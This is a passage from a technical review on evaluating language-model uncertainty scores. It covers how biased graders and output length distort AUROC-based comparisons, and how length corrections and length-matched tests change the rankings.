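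When *a* and *b* are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.60 as 0.58. The formula pulls every value toward 0.5, although the paper calls the estimate unbiased. The scores still rank in the same order as long as *a* + *b* is greater than 1 and the test set is large enough to average out chance.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive a similar formula for a grader that flips each label with probability *p*. The AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, which matches the result above when half the answers are correct. Random errors shrink this distance more when the numbers of correct and incorrect answers are unequal. If 90% of answers are correct and the grader flips 10% of the labels, half of the answers marked incorrect are really correct, and a true AUROC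 of 0.80 becomes 0.65.

The proof does not hold when the grader's errors depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score. Suppose the grader tends to reject correct answers that have high uncertainty scores. If it wrongly rejects one of two correct answers, the rejected one will usually have the higher score. AUROC then counts the pair as correctly ranked even though both answers are correct, so the measured AUROC is too high. If the grader instead tends to reject correct answers with low uncertainty scores, the measured AUROC is too low. The size of the bias differs between uncertainty scores, so it can change how the scores rank against each other.

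For example, suppose there are four short answers and four long ones, and two of each are correct. A score that depends only on length gives every short answer 0.2 and every long answer 0.8. With true labels, there are 16 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The score ranks four pairs correctly, four incorrectly, and eight as ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose a grader now marks both correct long answers wrong. That leaves two short answers marked correct, and two short and four long answers marked incorrect. Of the 12 pairs, eight are in the right order and four are ties, so the measured AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83, counting each tie as half. The table also includes a perfect uncertainty score, which gives 0.1 to every correct answer and 0.9 to every incorrect one, and a second grader whose two errors are unrelated to length.

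| Score | True labels | Both correct long answers marked wrong | One correct short and one correct long answer marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both graders label six of the eight answers correctly. The first makes a perfect score and a useless one look equally good, while the second still ranks the perfect score first, but with a smaller lead. A grader's accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether it will rank scores fairly, because the ranking also depends on which answers the grader gets wrong.

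An uncertainty score does not normally use the grader's labels, and the grader does not use the score, so any link between them has to come through the question or the answer. Answer length is the clearest example of such a link, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could also create one. A model may give rare words low probabilities, and they are also less likely to match the words of the reference answer.

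### What happened when the grader changed

Santilli and colleagues tested eight scores on four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) with four models of about 7 billion parameters. The models had to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence". The team graded the same answers with seven graders, some at several thresholds. For comparison, four people labelled each of 450 answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

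The table shows how well the main graders agreed with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column is the rank correlation between a grader's verdicts and the number of tokens in the answer.

| Grader | Kappa with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
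| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

Agreement among the human labellers was 0.83 to 0.86, so the two model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L F1 did worst at its highest threshold because full-sentence answers rarely overlap enough with short references to pass, and a grader that marks nearly every answer as wrong has a kappa close to zero.

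Changing the grader also changed the ranking of the scores, most of all for sequence probability, perplexity and the probes. Sequence probability had a correlation of −0.9 with answer length, while perplexity had a weak positive correlation of 0.3. A grader that rejects long answers therefore makes sequence probability look better and tends to make perplexity look worse.

The two probes of the models' internal activity were trained on labels from different graders. The confidence of the probe trained on word-overlap labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length, while the confidence of the probe trained on a model judge's labels had no correlation with length. So a biased grader can affect a trained score in both training and testing.

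The team also tried using answer length alone, in tokens or characters, as a score. Length was competitive with real uncertainty scores under the word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under the model judges. ROUGE-L recall, AlignScore and the prompted judge gave more stable rankings than the other graders.

These results cast doubt on some older comparisons. Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may explain the high ranking of sequence probability in a 2023 paper on LM-Polygraph. The later LM-Polygraph benchmark is less likely to have this problem on trivia and passage questions, which it graded mainly with AlignScore. Kuhn and colleagues graded answers by word overlap in their early tests of semantic entropy, so the exact size of the advantages they found is uncertain.

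### How far scores fall under a model judge

*The Illusion of Progress* tested six scores on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It graded the answers with ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and then with a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA question sets, for prompts without example answers. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet are computed from the models' internal activity.

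| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

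For Mistral, all six scores fell when the model judge replaced ROUGE-L. Perplexity on NQ-Open fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the new value; relative to the original value, the drop is 31%. For Llama, three of the six scores improved, some only slightly, so grading with ROUGE-L does not inflate every score.

Under ROUGE-L, answer length alone beat all six scores for both models. Mistral often wrote long answers even though the prompt asked for brief ones. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct. A score that favors short answers does well when the grader marks few longer ones correct.

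Two other results fit this explanation. Adding five example questions with short answers to the prompt reduced the drop in Mistral's AUROC for semantic entropy from 0.070 to 0.018. The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their factual content. With four repetitions, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Under the model judge, length ranked fourth among the table's seven rows for Llama and third for Mistral, whereas it came last in the experiment by Santilli and colleagues. The prompt may explain the difference. When a model is asked to answer in a few words, a long answer may contain hedging, a refusal or an unsupported elaboration, and the judge's refusals also counted as errors. When every answer has to be a full sentence, length may carry less information. Better grading removes the false part of the association between length and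 errors, but some of the association can be real.

None of the AUROCs is below 0.5, even for the weakest scores. The researchers may have reversed a score wherever it ranked answers the wrong way round, which would make weak scores look better than they are under both graders.

The paper's evidence that its judge is accurate is also less general than it looks. Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, which the researchers chose because the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed on them. Agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The sample helps show which grader is right when they disagree, but not how often either is right on ordinary answers.

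### Model judges make errors too

Both papers recommend model judges, and Ilia and Aziz tested how well this remedy works. They computed the true AUROC of seven scores from human labels, then recomputed it from automatic graders' labels. The answers came from four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from AmbigQA, which has both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. They labelled 100 answers for each of 12 combinations of model and question type.

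They sorted the graders by F1, which here measures how well a grader's "correct" labels match the human ones. Graders with an F1 below 0.3 could reverse the results. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the sampled answers had the lowest true AUROC of the seven scores, 0.67, but these graders raised its AUROC by 0.29 on average, placing it close to first. For Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions, P(True) was the best score, with a true AUROC of 0.79, but these graders lowered its AUROC by 0.37, to below chance.

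Graders with an F1 above 0.7 did much better but still distorted the results. This group included model judges and, in some cases, word overlap with a well-chosen threshold. On average across the 12 combinations, these graders lowered the best score's AUROC by about 0.04 and left the worst score's almost unchanged. The largest drop was 0.11, for stated confidence with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, where the true AUROC was 0.92.

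Part of this pattern would appear even without shared bias. Random grading errors pull every AUROC toward 0.5, so the scores furthest above 0.5 lose the most. Choosing the best of seven scores on only 100 answers also favours scores that matched the human labels partly by chance. Stronger evidence of shared errors comes from graders that agree with people about equally well but rank the scores differently. Ilia and Aziz found such differences even among graders with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9.

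On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.1 and the model judge GPT-5.4-mini had similar F1 values. But ROUGE-L's errors seemed to hurt mainly stated confidence, while GPT-5.4-mini's errors seemed to hurt sequence probability more.

Good overall agreement therefore doesn't rule out a serious bias. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) checks its judge more carefully than most papers do. Two judges gave identical ratings to 93 of 100 answers, and the main judge disagreed with a human check on fewer than 6% of another 100. But suppose a judge grades 100 answers, half of them correct, and its only errors are to mark the six correct answers with the highest uncertainty scores as wrong. Those errors would raise the AUROC of a useless score from 0.50 to about 0.61, an increase larger than the gap between many competing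 methods.

A judge that resembles the model under test could cause errors of this kind. If both models learned the same false claim, the tested model may state it with high confidence and the judge may mark it correct, which would make the confidence score look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues raise this concern about using one model both to compute a score and to grade the answers. They also suggest that vocabulary or writing style could influence both a judge and a stated confidence score.

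The reference answer limits this problem, because the judge has to compare two texts and does not need to know the fact. The human labels are also reassuring, because the judge in that experiment, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, even though it belongs to the same family as the model whose answers they labelled. Neither that experiment nor the one by Ilia and Aziz separates the effect of a shared family from a judge's general quality. Separating the two would require related and unrelated judges of similar quality to grade the same answers, with human labels for comparison.

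### Several judges, exact checks and human labels

Using one judge also lets chance affect the score and makes selective reporting possible. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the choice of a single judge could give an AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04. They also found that picking the most favourable grader, instead of averaging over several model judges, raised the share of tests in which perplexity ranked among the top three methods from 12.5% to 44.4%. For answer length, the share rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

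As a remedy, they compute the AUROC separately for each of several judges and prompts, then average the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and adding more than about ten helped little. Averaging reduces errors that differ between judges, but it cannot remove a bias they all share.

Some tasks don't need a model judge because a program can check the answers exactly, for example by testing whether computer code works or whether a text meets formal constraints. On one constrained-writing test, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that grading with most model judges ranked the uncertainty scores quite differently from grading with the exact check. Only the largest judges came closer, and only with a prompt adapted to the task. The reference was one of many valid texts, so a judge could reject a valid answer because its meaning was different. A judge that works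 well on trivia may therefore fail on another task.

When answers can't be checked exactly, the most direct safeguard is to test the grader in the same comparison it will be used for. Of the 61 papers with automatic grading in the review by Ilia and Aziz, only 14 compared the grader with people. They recommend going further by computing each score's AUROC from both human and automatic labels and checking whether the values and rankings agree. A hundred human labels can be enough to detect a large distortion, but detecting small differences between scores takes more, because with half the answers correct, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.04.

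## Why do scores change with the length of the output?

Scoring a whole output from its token probabilities requires adding or averaging over the tokens. Adding makes long outputs look less certain, while averaging usually makes them look more certain, even if the model is equally sure of the fact they state.

### One fact in one token or six

A model asked for the capital of Australia could answer "Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Suppose each word is one token, "Canberra" has probability 0.8 in both answers, and each of the other five words has probability 0.95.

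| Score | One token | Six tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 0.62 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.22 | (0.22 + 5 × 0.05) / 6 = 0.08 |

The sentence looks less certain than the single word on the first score and more certain on the second. Both differences come from the five extra words, which add uncertainty only about wording, not about which city is the capital of Australia.

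Averaging can reverse a ranking. If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.5 in the sentence, the sentence's average would be 0.16, which still looks safer than the one-word answer with its probability of 0.8. The averages would be equal only if the probability of "Canberra" in the sentence fell to about 0.34.

More generally, let the key token have a negative log-likelihood of *a* and each of the other *T* − 1 tokens a value of *b*. Then

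$$\text{sum} = a + (T-1)\,b, \qquad \text{mean} = b + \frac{a-b}{T}$$

Adding tokens never lowers the sum of the negative log-likelihoods, because each one is at least zero. The mean moves toward *b*, the average negative log-likelihood of the extra tokens, so it falls if they are easier to predict than the key token and rises if they are harder. At 21 tokens, the example has a sequence probability of 0.29 and a mean negative log-likelihood of 0.06.

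Ielanskyi and colleagues call simply dividing by length an ad hoc solution and describe an alternative, TokenSAR, which weights tokens by meaning. If "Canberra" had a weight of 0.75 and the other words 0.05 each, the sentence's weighted average would be 0.18, much closer to the 0.22 of the one-word answer.

### Opposite slopes in real outputs

*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) studied when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, and found both distortions. On French-to-English translation, a rule based on the sum of log probabilities passed questions on mostly when the small model's output was long, while a rule based on the average did so too often when the output was short. An ideal rule, which used the actual difference in quality between the two models' translations, also passed on more questions with long outputs, but the tendency was weaker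 than with the sum. The small model's longest translations tended to repeat phrases, so length was partly a sign of quality.

The better rule depended on the task. The researchers scored each rule by plotting output quality against the share of questions passed on and measuring the area under the curve. On French-to-English translation, the sum beat random selection by 2.8%, while the average was 1.0% worse than random. On trivia questions, the sum was 13.1% worse than random, while the average was 3.6% better.

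Vashurin and colleagues measured the effect of length on newer models. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B to translate eight datasets into English. Llama and Gemma also wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and solved school mathematics problems. For each task, the team fitted a straight line relating each uncertainty score to output length, using 2,000 examples per dataset.

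The table gives the range of slopes across models and datasets, in the paper's normalised units. A positive slope for a score means that longer outputs look less certain. The last column gives the slope of output quality, measured by COMET (a trained model that rates translations) for translation, AlignScore for summaries and accuracy for mathematics.

| Task | Sequence probability | Mean negative log-likelihood | Mean token entropy | Quality |
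|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 to 0.63 | −0.18 to 0.00 | −0.24 to −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Summaries | 0.05 to 0.14 | −0.30 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.28 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 to 0.42 | about −0.1 | about −0.1 | −0.28 to −0.19 |

In all 24 combinations of model and translation dataset, the uncertainty score based on sequence probability rose with output length, while both averaged scores fell. Dividing by length therefore left a weaker dependence on length, in the opposite direction.

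Whether it is harmful for a score to change with length depends on how quality changes with length. Longer mathematics solutions were wrong more often, so sequence probability usefully gave them higher uncertainty, while the averages made them look safer. Longer summaries were slightly better, so the lower uncertainty that the averages gave them was partly justified.

The evidence on translation is less clear. Vashurin and colleagues measured translation quality in three ways, and 45 of the 72 resulting slopes have a p-value below 0.05. They nevertheless write that most of the slopes are not statistically significant, and they treat translation quality as independent of length. Most of these slopes are small compared with those of sequence probability, but not compared with those of averaged scores such as mean token entropy. On one German-to-English dataset, Llama's longer translations had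 lower COMET ratings (a slope of −0.18) but looked more certain by mean token entropy (−0.13).

Scores that compare sampled answers can also vary with length. Vashurin and colleagues tested one based on word overlap among the samples. Its slope against output length was between −0.16 and 0.09 on translation, but 0.22 and 0.28 on mathematics. The mathematics slopes are about as steep as the fall in accuracy with length, so they may reflect real errors.

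A score can also correlate with length without adding or averaging. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests a confidence score taken from the first token of an answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models. Most of this correlation arose because wrong answers were longer and had lower confidence scores. It shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was correct. On TriviaQA, more of the correlation remained after this control, up to −0.18.

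Not every study finds that scores change with length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examined length on the only one of its datasets where response length varied widely. The uncertainty scores had no consistent relationship with length, even though, for one model, the share of responses containing false or unsupported content rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

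### Why longer outputs have lower averages

The mean negative log-likelihood falls with length only if longer outputs contain a larger share of tokens that the model gives high probability. One possible reason is that text becomes more predictable as it goes on. Suppose the first ten tokens of every output have a negative log-likelihood of 0.6 each and all later tokens 0.2. A 20-token output then averages 0.40 and a 100-token output 0.24, although they have the same values at every position they share.

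Gupta and colleagues found that later tokens had higher average probabilities in translation. This evidence is limited because only long outputs have late tokens, and long outputs may differ from short ones in other ways.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) provide stronger evidence in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They measured the exponential of the average entropy, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In Llama models, this number usually fell as the output got longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. They then replaced the start of the model's text with random tokens and let the model continue. The number jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on what it has already written.

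This pattern is not universal. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), models' confidence started high, dropped sharply, stayed level for most of the response and recovered slightly at the end. A longer response could then have a higher average uncertainty, because the confident opening would make up a smaller share of it.

The mix of tokens may also contribute. The higher certainty of digits and later word pieces that Zhou and colleagues found with the logit gap also appeared with their three other measures, on average for every one of their five models. Mathematical symbols and formatting were more certain than ordinary text too. Entropy, computed from the top 20 tokens, averaged:

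| Kind of token | Mean entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.54 |
| Formatting and punctuation | 0.24 |
| Mathematical symbols | 0.16 |
| Digits | 0.05 |
| First piece of a two-piece word | 0.45 |
| Second piece of a two-piece word | 0.05 |

With these values, replacing ordinary text with digits in a fifth of an output's positions would lower its mean token entropy by about 0.10. If longer outputs contain a larger share of calculation or formatting, their mean entropy will be lower for that reason alone.

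Word pieces affect length more directly. Splitting a long name into two tokens adds a token that is usually easy to predict. A translation full of long names could therefore have more tokens and appear more certain than another with the same number of words.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether either effect explains the slopes that Vashurin and colleagues measured. They did not compare the token mix of long and short outputs, and their data came from reasoning models solving mathematics and science problems, with responses averaging about 10,000 tokens. The token mix plausibly contributes to the slope of averaged scores, but nobody has shown how much.

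### Subtracting the length trend

A developer can estimate the slope and subtract it, whatever its cause. Vashurin and colleagues propose a correction called UNCERTAINTY-LINE. When quality does not depend on length, it fits a straight line, û(*y*) = α|*y*| + β, to predict an output's score *u*(*y*) from its length |*y*|, and ranks outputs by the residual *u*(*y*) − û(*y*). This version needs no labels because it uses only lengths and scores. It works with any score and requires no change to the model.

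For summaries and mathematics, where quality does vary with length, a second version fits another line, *q̂*(*y*) = δ|*y*| + γ, which predicts quality from length, and uses it to put the real trend back:

$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y)$$

The minus sign before *q̂* is there because high quality should mean low uncertainty.

Suppose two mathematics solutions of 100 and 200 tokens both have a mean token entropy of 0.33. The first line predicts an entropy of 0.35 for the shorter solution and 0.30 for the longer one. The second line predicts accuracies of 0.80 and 0.60, respectively.

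| Solution | Score | After subtracting the length trend | After adding back the quality trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.33 | −0.02 | −0.82 |
| 200 tokens | 0.33 | 0.03 | −0.57 |

The raw scores are tied, but the corrected score ranks the longer solution as more uncertain, by 0.25. Removing the spurious trend accounts for 0.05 of that gap, and restoring the real trend accounts for the other 0.20.

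The second version needs graded outputs to fit its quality line. If the grader wrongly rejects long answers, as Santilli and colleagues found for word-overlap graders, the correction builds that bias into the score. The formula also adds quantities in different units without weighting them. A predicted accuracy between 0 and 1 can outweigh a mean entropy of 0.3 but hardly affects a summed negative log-likelihood of 30, so the result depends on how a developer scales the two.

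### Gains and failures

Vashurin and colleagues tested the correction with the prediction-rejection ratio. They used the version without labels for translation and the version with labels for the other tasks. The table shows the average change in the ratio. COMET, XCOMET and MetricX are three ways of rating the same translations.

| Score | COMET | XCOMET | MetricX | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
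| Sequence probability | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Word overlap among samples | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The gains in the mathematics column are consistent with the slopes. The averages, which had sloped in the wrong direction, gained most. For Gemma, the ratio for mean token entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.40. Sequence probability already sloped in the right direction and gained nothing. Word overlap gained little on translation, where its slopes were usually small.

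Some differences between scores came mostly from how they handle length. When Llama translated from Finnish and COMET supplied the ratings, sequence probability had a ratio of 0.19 and mean negative log-likelihood had 0.52. The correction raised the ratio for sequence probability to 0.47 and left the ratio for mean negative log-likelihood at 0.52. Corrected mean token entropy was best or tied for best in 22 of the 24 translation tests rated by COMET.

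The correction also made some scores worse:

- Under XCOMET, mean token entropy on Finnish-to-English translation fell by 0.02 or 0.03 for all three models.
- For Llama on the newer Russian-to-English dataset, sequence probability fell from 0.43 to 0.41 under COMET and from 0.37 to 0.34 under XCOMET.
- For Llama on the newer German-to-English dataset, word overlap among samples fell from 0.46 to 0.40 under COMET.
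- On Llama's summaries, the best corrected score only equalled the best uncorrected one, at 0.37.

The Finnish result may come from the assumption that translation quality does not depend on length. XCOMET ratings rose with length on that dataset, so the downward slope of mean token entropy partly reflected quality, and the version without labels removed that slope. This can't be the whole explanation, because XCOMET ratings also rose with length on the newer Russian dataset, where the correction raised Llama's ratio for mean token entropy from 0.32 to 0.51.

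### Is a straight line good enough?

The straight line may fit averaged scores poorly. In the Canberra example, the sum grows by the same amount with every extra token, so it follows a straight line. The mean is *b* + (*a* − *b*)/*T*, which falls steeply over the first few tokens and then flattens out. It drops by 0.14 between one token and six, but by less than 0.01 between 21 tokens and 101. A line fitted to a mixture of one-word answers and paragraphs would therefore correct both badly. Vashurin and colleagues tested translations, summaries and worked solutions, few of which are one word long.

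They also tried curves with a squared term, and with both squared and cubed terms, but only for Llama's translations. Averaging their COMET results over the eight datasets gives these prediction-rejection ratios:

| Score | No correction | Straight line | Squared term | Squared and cubed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
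| Mean token entropy | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The straight line did about as well as the most flexible curve for both averages. Sequence probability did slightly better with a curve, although, judging by the arithmetic, its trend should be straighter than those of the averages. Adding only a squared term to the line removed most of the averages' gains. A curve with a squared term always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as a line does, so the loss must come from how it ranks new outputs. A few very long outputs may have distorted the curve.

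These results support the line as a reasonable first correction for translation, but they do not cover summaries or mathematics. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a line may not be enough for dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall in phases.

Even a perfect length-correction curve would remove only the average trend in scores, and their spread could still depend on length. If token values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, their sum would have a standard deviation of 2.5 over 25 tokens and 5 over 100 tokens, so long outputs would still be overrepresented at both ends of a ranking by corrected sums. For averages, the standard deviations would be 0.10 and 0.05, so short outputs would be overrepresented at both ends instead. A filter that rejects the most uncertain tenth of outputs could therefore still select by length after the correction.

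## Do scores still predict errors among outputs of similar length?

Several scores still predict errors, but only modestly. When Braun and colleagues compared only outputs of similar length from three reasoning models, the best established scores had an AUROC of about 0.66. Length itself had predicted errors better than most of those scores before the matching, but was close to chance afterward.

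### Ten length groups

Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small each answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and TriviaQA. Each model answered every question three times. Wrong outputs were longer on all four benchmarks, with a median length 1.33 to 4.79 times that of correct ones. To compare outputs of similar length, the researchers divided the outputs from each model, benchmark and run into ten equal groups by token count.

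The table lists the scores from the largest loss to the smallest. U-Lens is the paper's own score.

| Score | AUROC, all outputs | AUROC, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| SentenceSAR | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Self-certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
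| DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.533 | 0.525 |

Before matching, length predicted errors better than nine of the other twelve scores. TokUR had done slightly better than length, but its result fell by 0.094 after matching. TokUR runs the model over the finished text five times, four of them with random noise added to some of the model's weights, and sums a measure of how much the predictions change. The sum grows with every token, so part of TokUR's success came from length. After matching, it did worse than mean token entropy, which needs no extra runs. SentenceSAR also starts from a sum, the total negative log-likelihood of each sampled answer. Feature-Gaps, whose result fell by 0.055, compares the model's internal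 activity under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and needs labelled answers.

Mean negative log-likelihood, mean token entropy, DeepConf and semantic entropy each lost less than 0.02. The test used a version of DeepConf that averages confidence over the whole output, so the result does not cover versions that use sliding windows or final segments. Semantic entropy requires ten sampled answers per question, but after matching it scored only 0.001 higher than mean token entropy.

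The small average losses hide changes in opposite directions. Each cell below gives the AUROC before and after matching.

| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.679 → 0.655 | 0.726 → 0.684 | 0.602 → 0.619 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.683 → 0.661 | 0.728 → 0.689 | 0.608 → 0.626 |
| DeepConf | 0.703 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.691 | 0.609 → 0.636 |
| Self-certainty | 0.678 → 0.561 | 0.722 → 0.691 | 0.608 → 0.624 |
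| Semantic entropy | 0.683 → 0.658 | 0.694 → 0.686 | 0.658 → 0.635 |

All four averaged scores predicted Magistral's errors better among outputs of similar length. This is probably because Magistral's longer outputs were wrong more often but had lower average uncertainty, so differences in length made the scores look less predictive. For the other two models, differences in length made the scores look more predictive. Self-certainty lost 0.117 on Gemma 4 and gained 0.016 on Magistral, so its average loss of 0.044 doesn't represent either model well.

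Differences of about 0.01 between scores mean little here because Gemma 4 made few errors. It answered 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, which leaves about 110 errors per run, or 11 per length group. The researchers excluded outputs that reached the token limit, so the test does not cover the longest traces.

### The U-Lens score and a padding test

U-Lens multiplies mean token entropy by a signal from the model's internal activity. Braun and colleagues built this signal from published lists of words that express doubt, such as "unclear" and "contradictory", or certainty, such as "undisputed" and "conclusive". They calculated which directions in the internal activity make the model more likely to write each word. They then subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions to get one direction for each of four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and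 general uncertainty. The signal measures how closely the activity aligns with these directions at the marker that ends the reasoning trace. It requires access to the internal activity, but no labelled answers or extra samples.

After outputs were matched by length, U-Lens had the highest AUROC for all three models, ahead of the next-best method by 0.022 on Gemma 4, 0.019 on Qwen3.5 and 0.047 on Magistral. Before matching, it led only on Qwen3.5. TokUR beat it on Gemma 4, and output length alone beat it on Magistral.

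Outputs of different lengths can also differ in other ways, so the researchers ran an experiment that changed only the length. They asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning trace. They then filled the trace with counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on), up to 20,000 tokens, and placed the same answer after it. At each length, they checked that the model would still have chosen that answer.

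The summed negative log-likelihood and TokUR rose as the counting got longer. The averaged scores moved toward those of the counting text, which is easy to predict, so the same answer looked more certain. The probability of the first token barely changed. The internal signal in U-Lens changed modestly and then levelled off.

This experiment tested only the internal signal, not the full U-Lens score. The full score multiplies that signal by mean token entropy, which padding lowers, so padding should make the full score indicate more certainty too. Counting is also much more predictable than real reasoning. The experiment shows that extra tokens can change a score while the answer stays the same, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary traces.

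### Debates between models

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, controlled for length in multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model answer a question, receive each other's answers and revise their own. They tested two such systems, each with Llama 4 Scout and with GPT-4o mini, on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, medicine, mathematics and programming, for a total of 20 settings with about 200 questions each. Their score, also called UMAS, averages the log sequence probabilities of all responses in the discussion, giving a revised response less weight if the responses it drew on had low confidence.

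The researchers divided the questions in each setting into four length groups. They also fitted a regression that predicts correctness from length and measured how much its AUROC rose when they added an uncertainty score as a second predictor. The table averages the results over the 20 settings.

| Score | AUROC, all outputs | AUROC, similar length | Gain over length in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
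| Length alone | 0.663 | 0.560 | – |
| Sequence probability | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.018 |
| Perplexity | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.019 |
| Entropy from several samples | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.041 |
| CoCoA | 0.625 | 0.587 | 0.020 |
| UMAS | 0.745 | 0.693 | 0.056 |

CoCoA combines the probability of an output with its similarity to other samples. Length alone predicted errors better than CoCoA and the three other existing scores before outputs were matched by length, but worse than all four afterwards. Only the top of the ranking stayed the same after matching, although the paper says that the ranking did not change. Entropy moved from behind CoCoA and sequence probability to clearly ahead of both.

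Four groups control length less tightly than ten. Length alone still had an AUROC of 0.560 within the groups, so it may also explain some of the performance that the other scores retained. UMAS is vulnerable to this problem because it sums log probabilities. When Li, Duan and colleagues rebuilt it from per-token averages, its AUROC over all outputs fell from 0.745 to 0.700. That was still well above the existing scores, so most of its advantage does not depend on the sum. In the regression, UMAS improved significantly on length in 14 of the 20 settings, compared with 5 for sequence probability.

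### Unsupported statements in summaries and answers

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* applied a similar control to RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions that models wrote from supplied documents. People had marked every passage that the documents did not support, so the labels could not reflect an automatic grader's preference for short answers. For Llama 2 13B, length was the best predictor of unsupported content, with an AUROC of 0.75. Within five groups of outputs of similar length, the average AUROC of length across the models was only 0.54 to 0.57.

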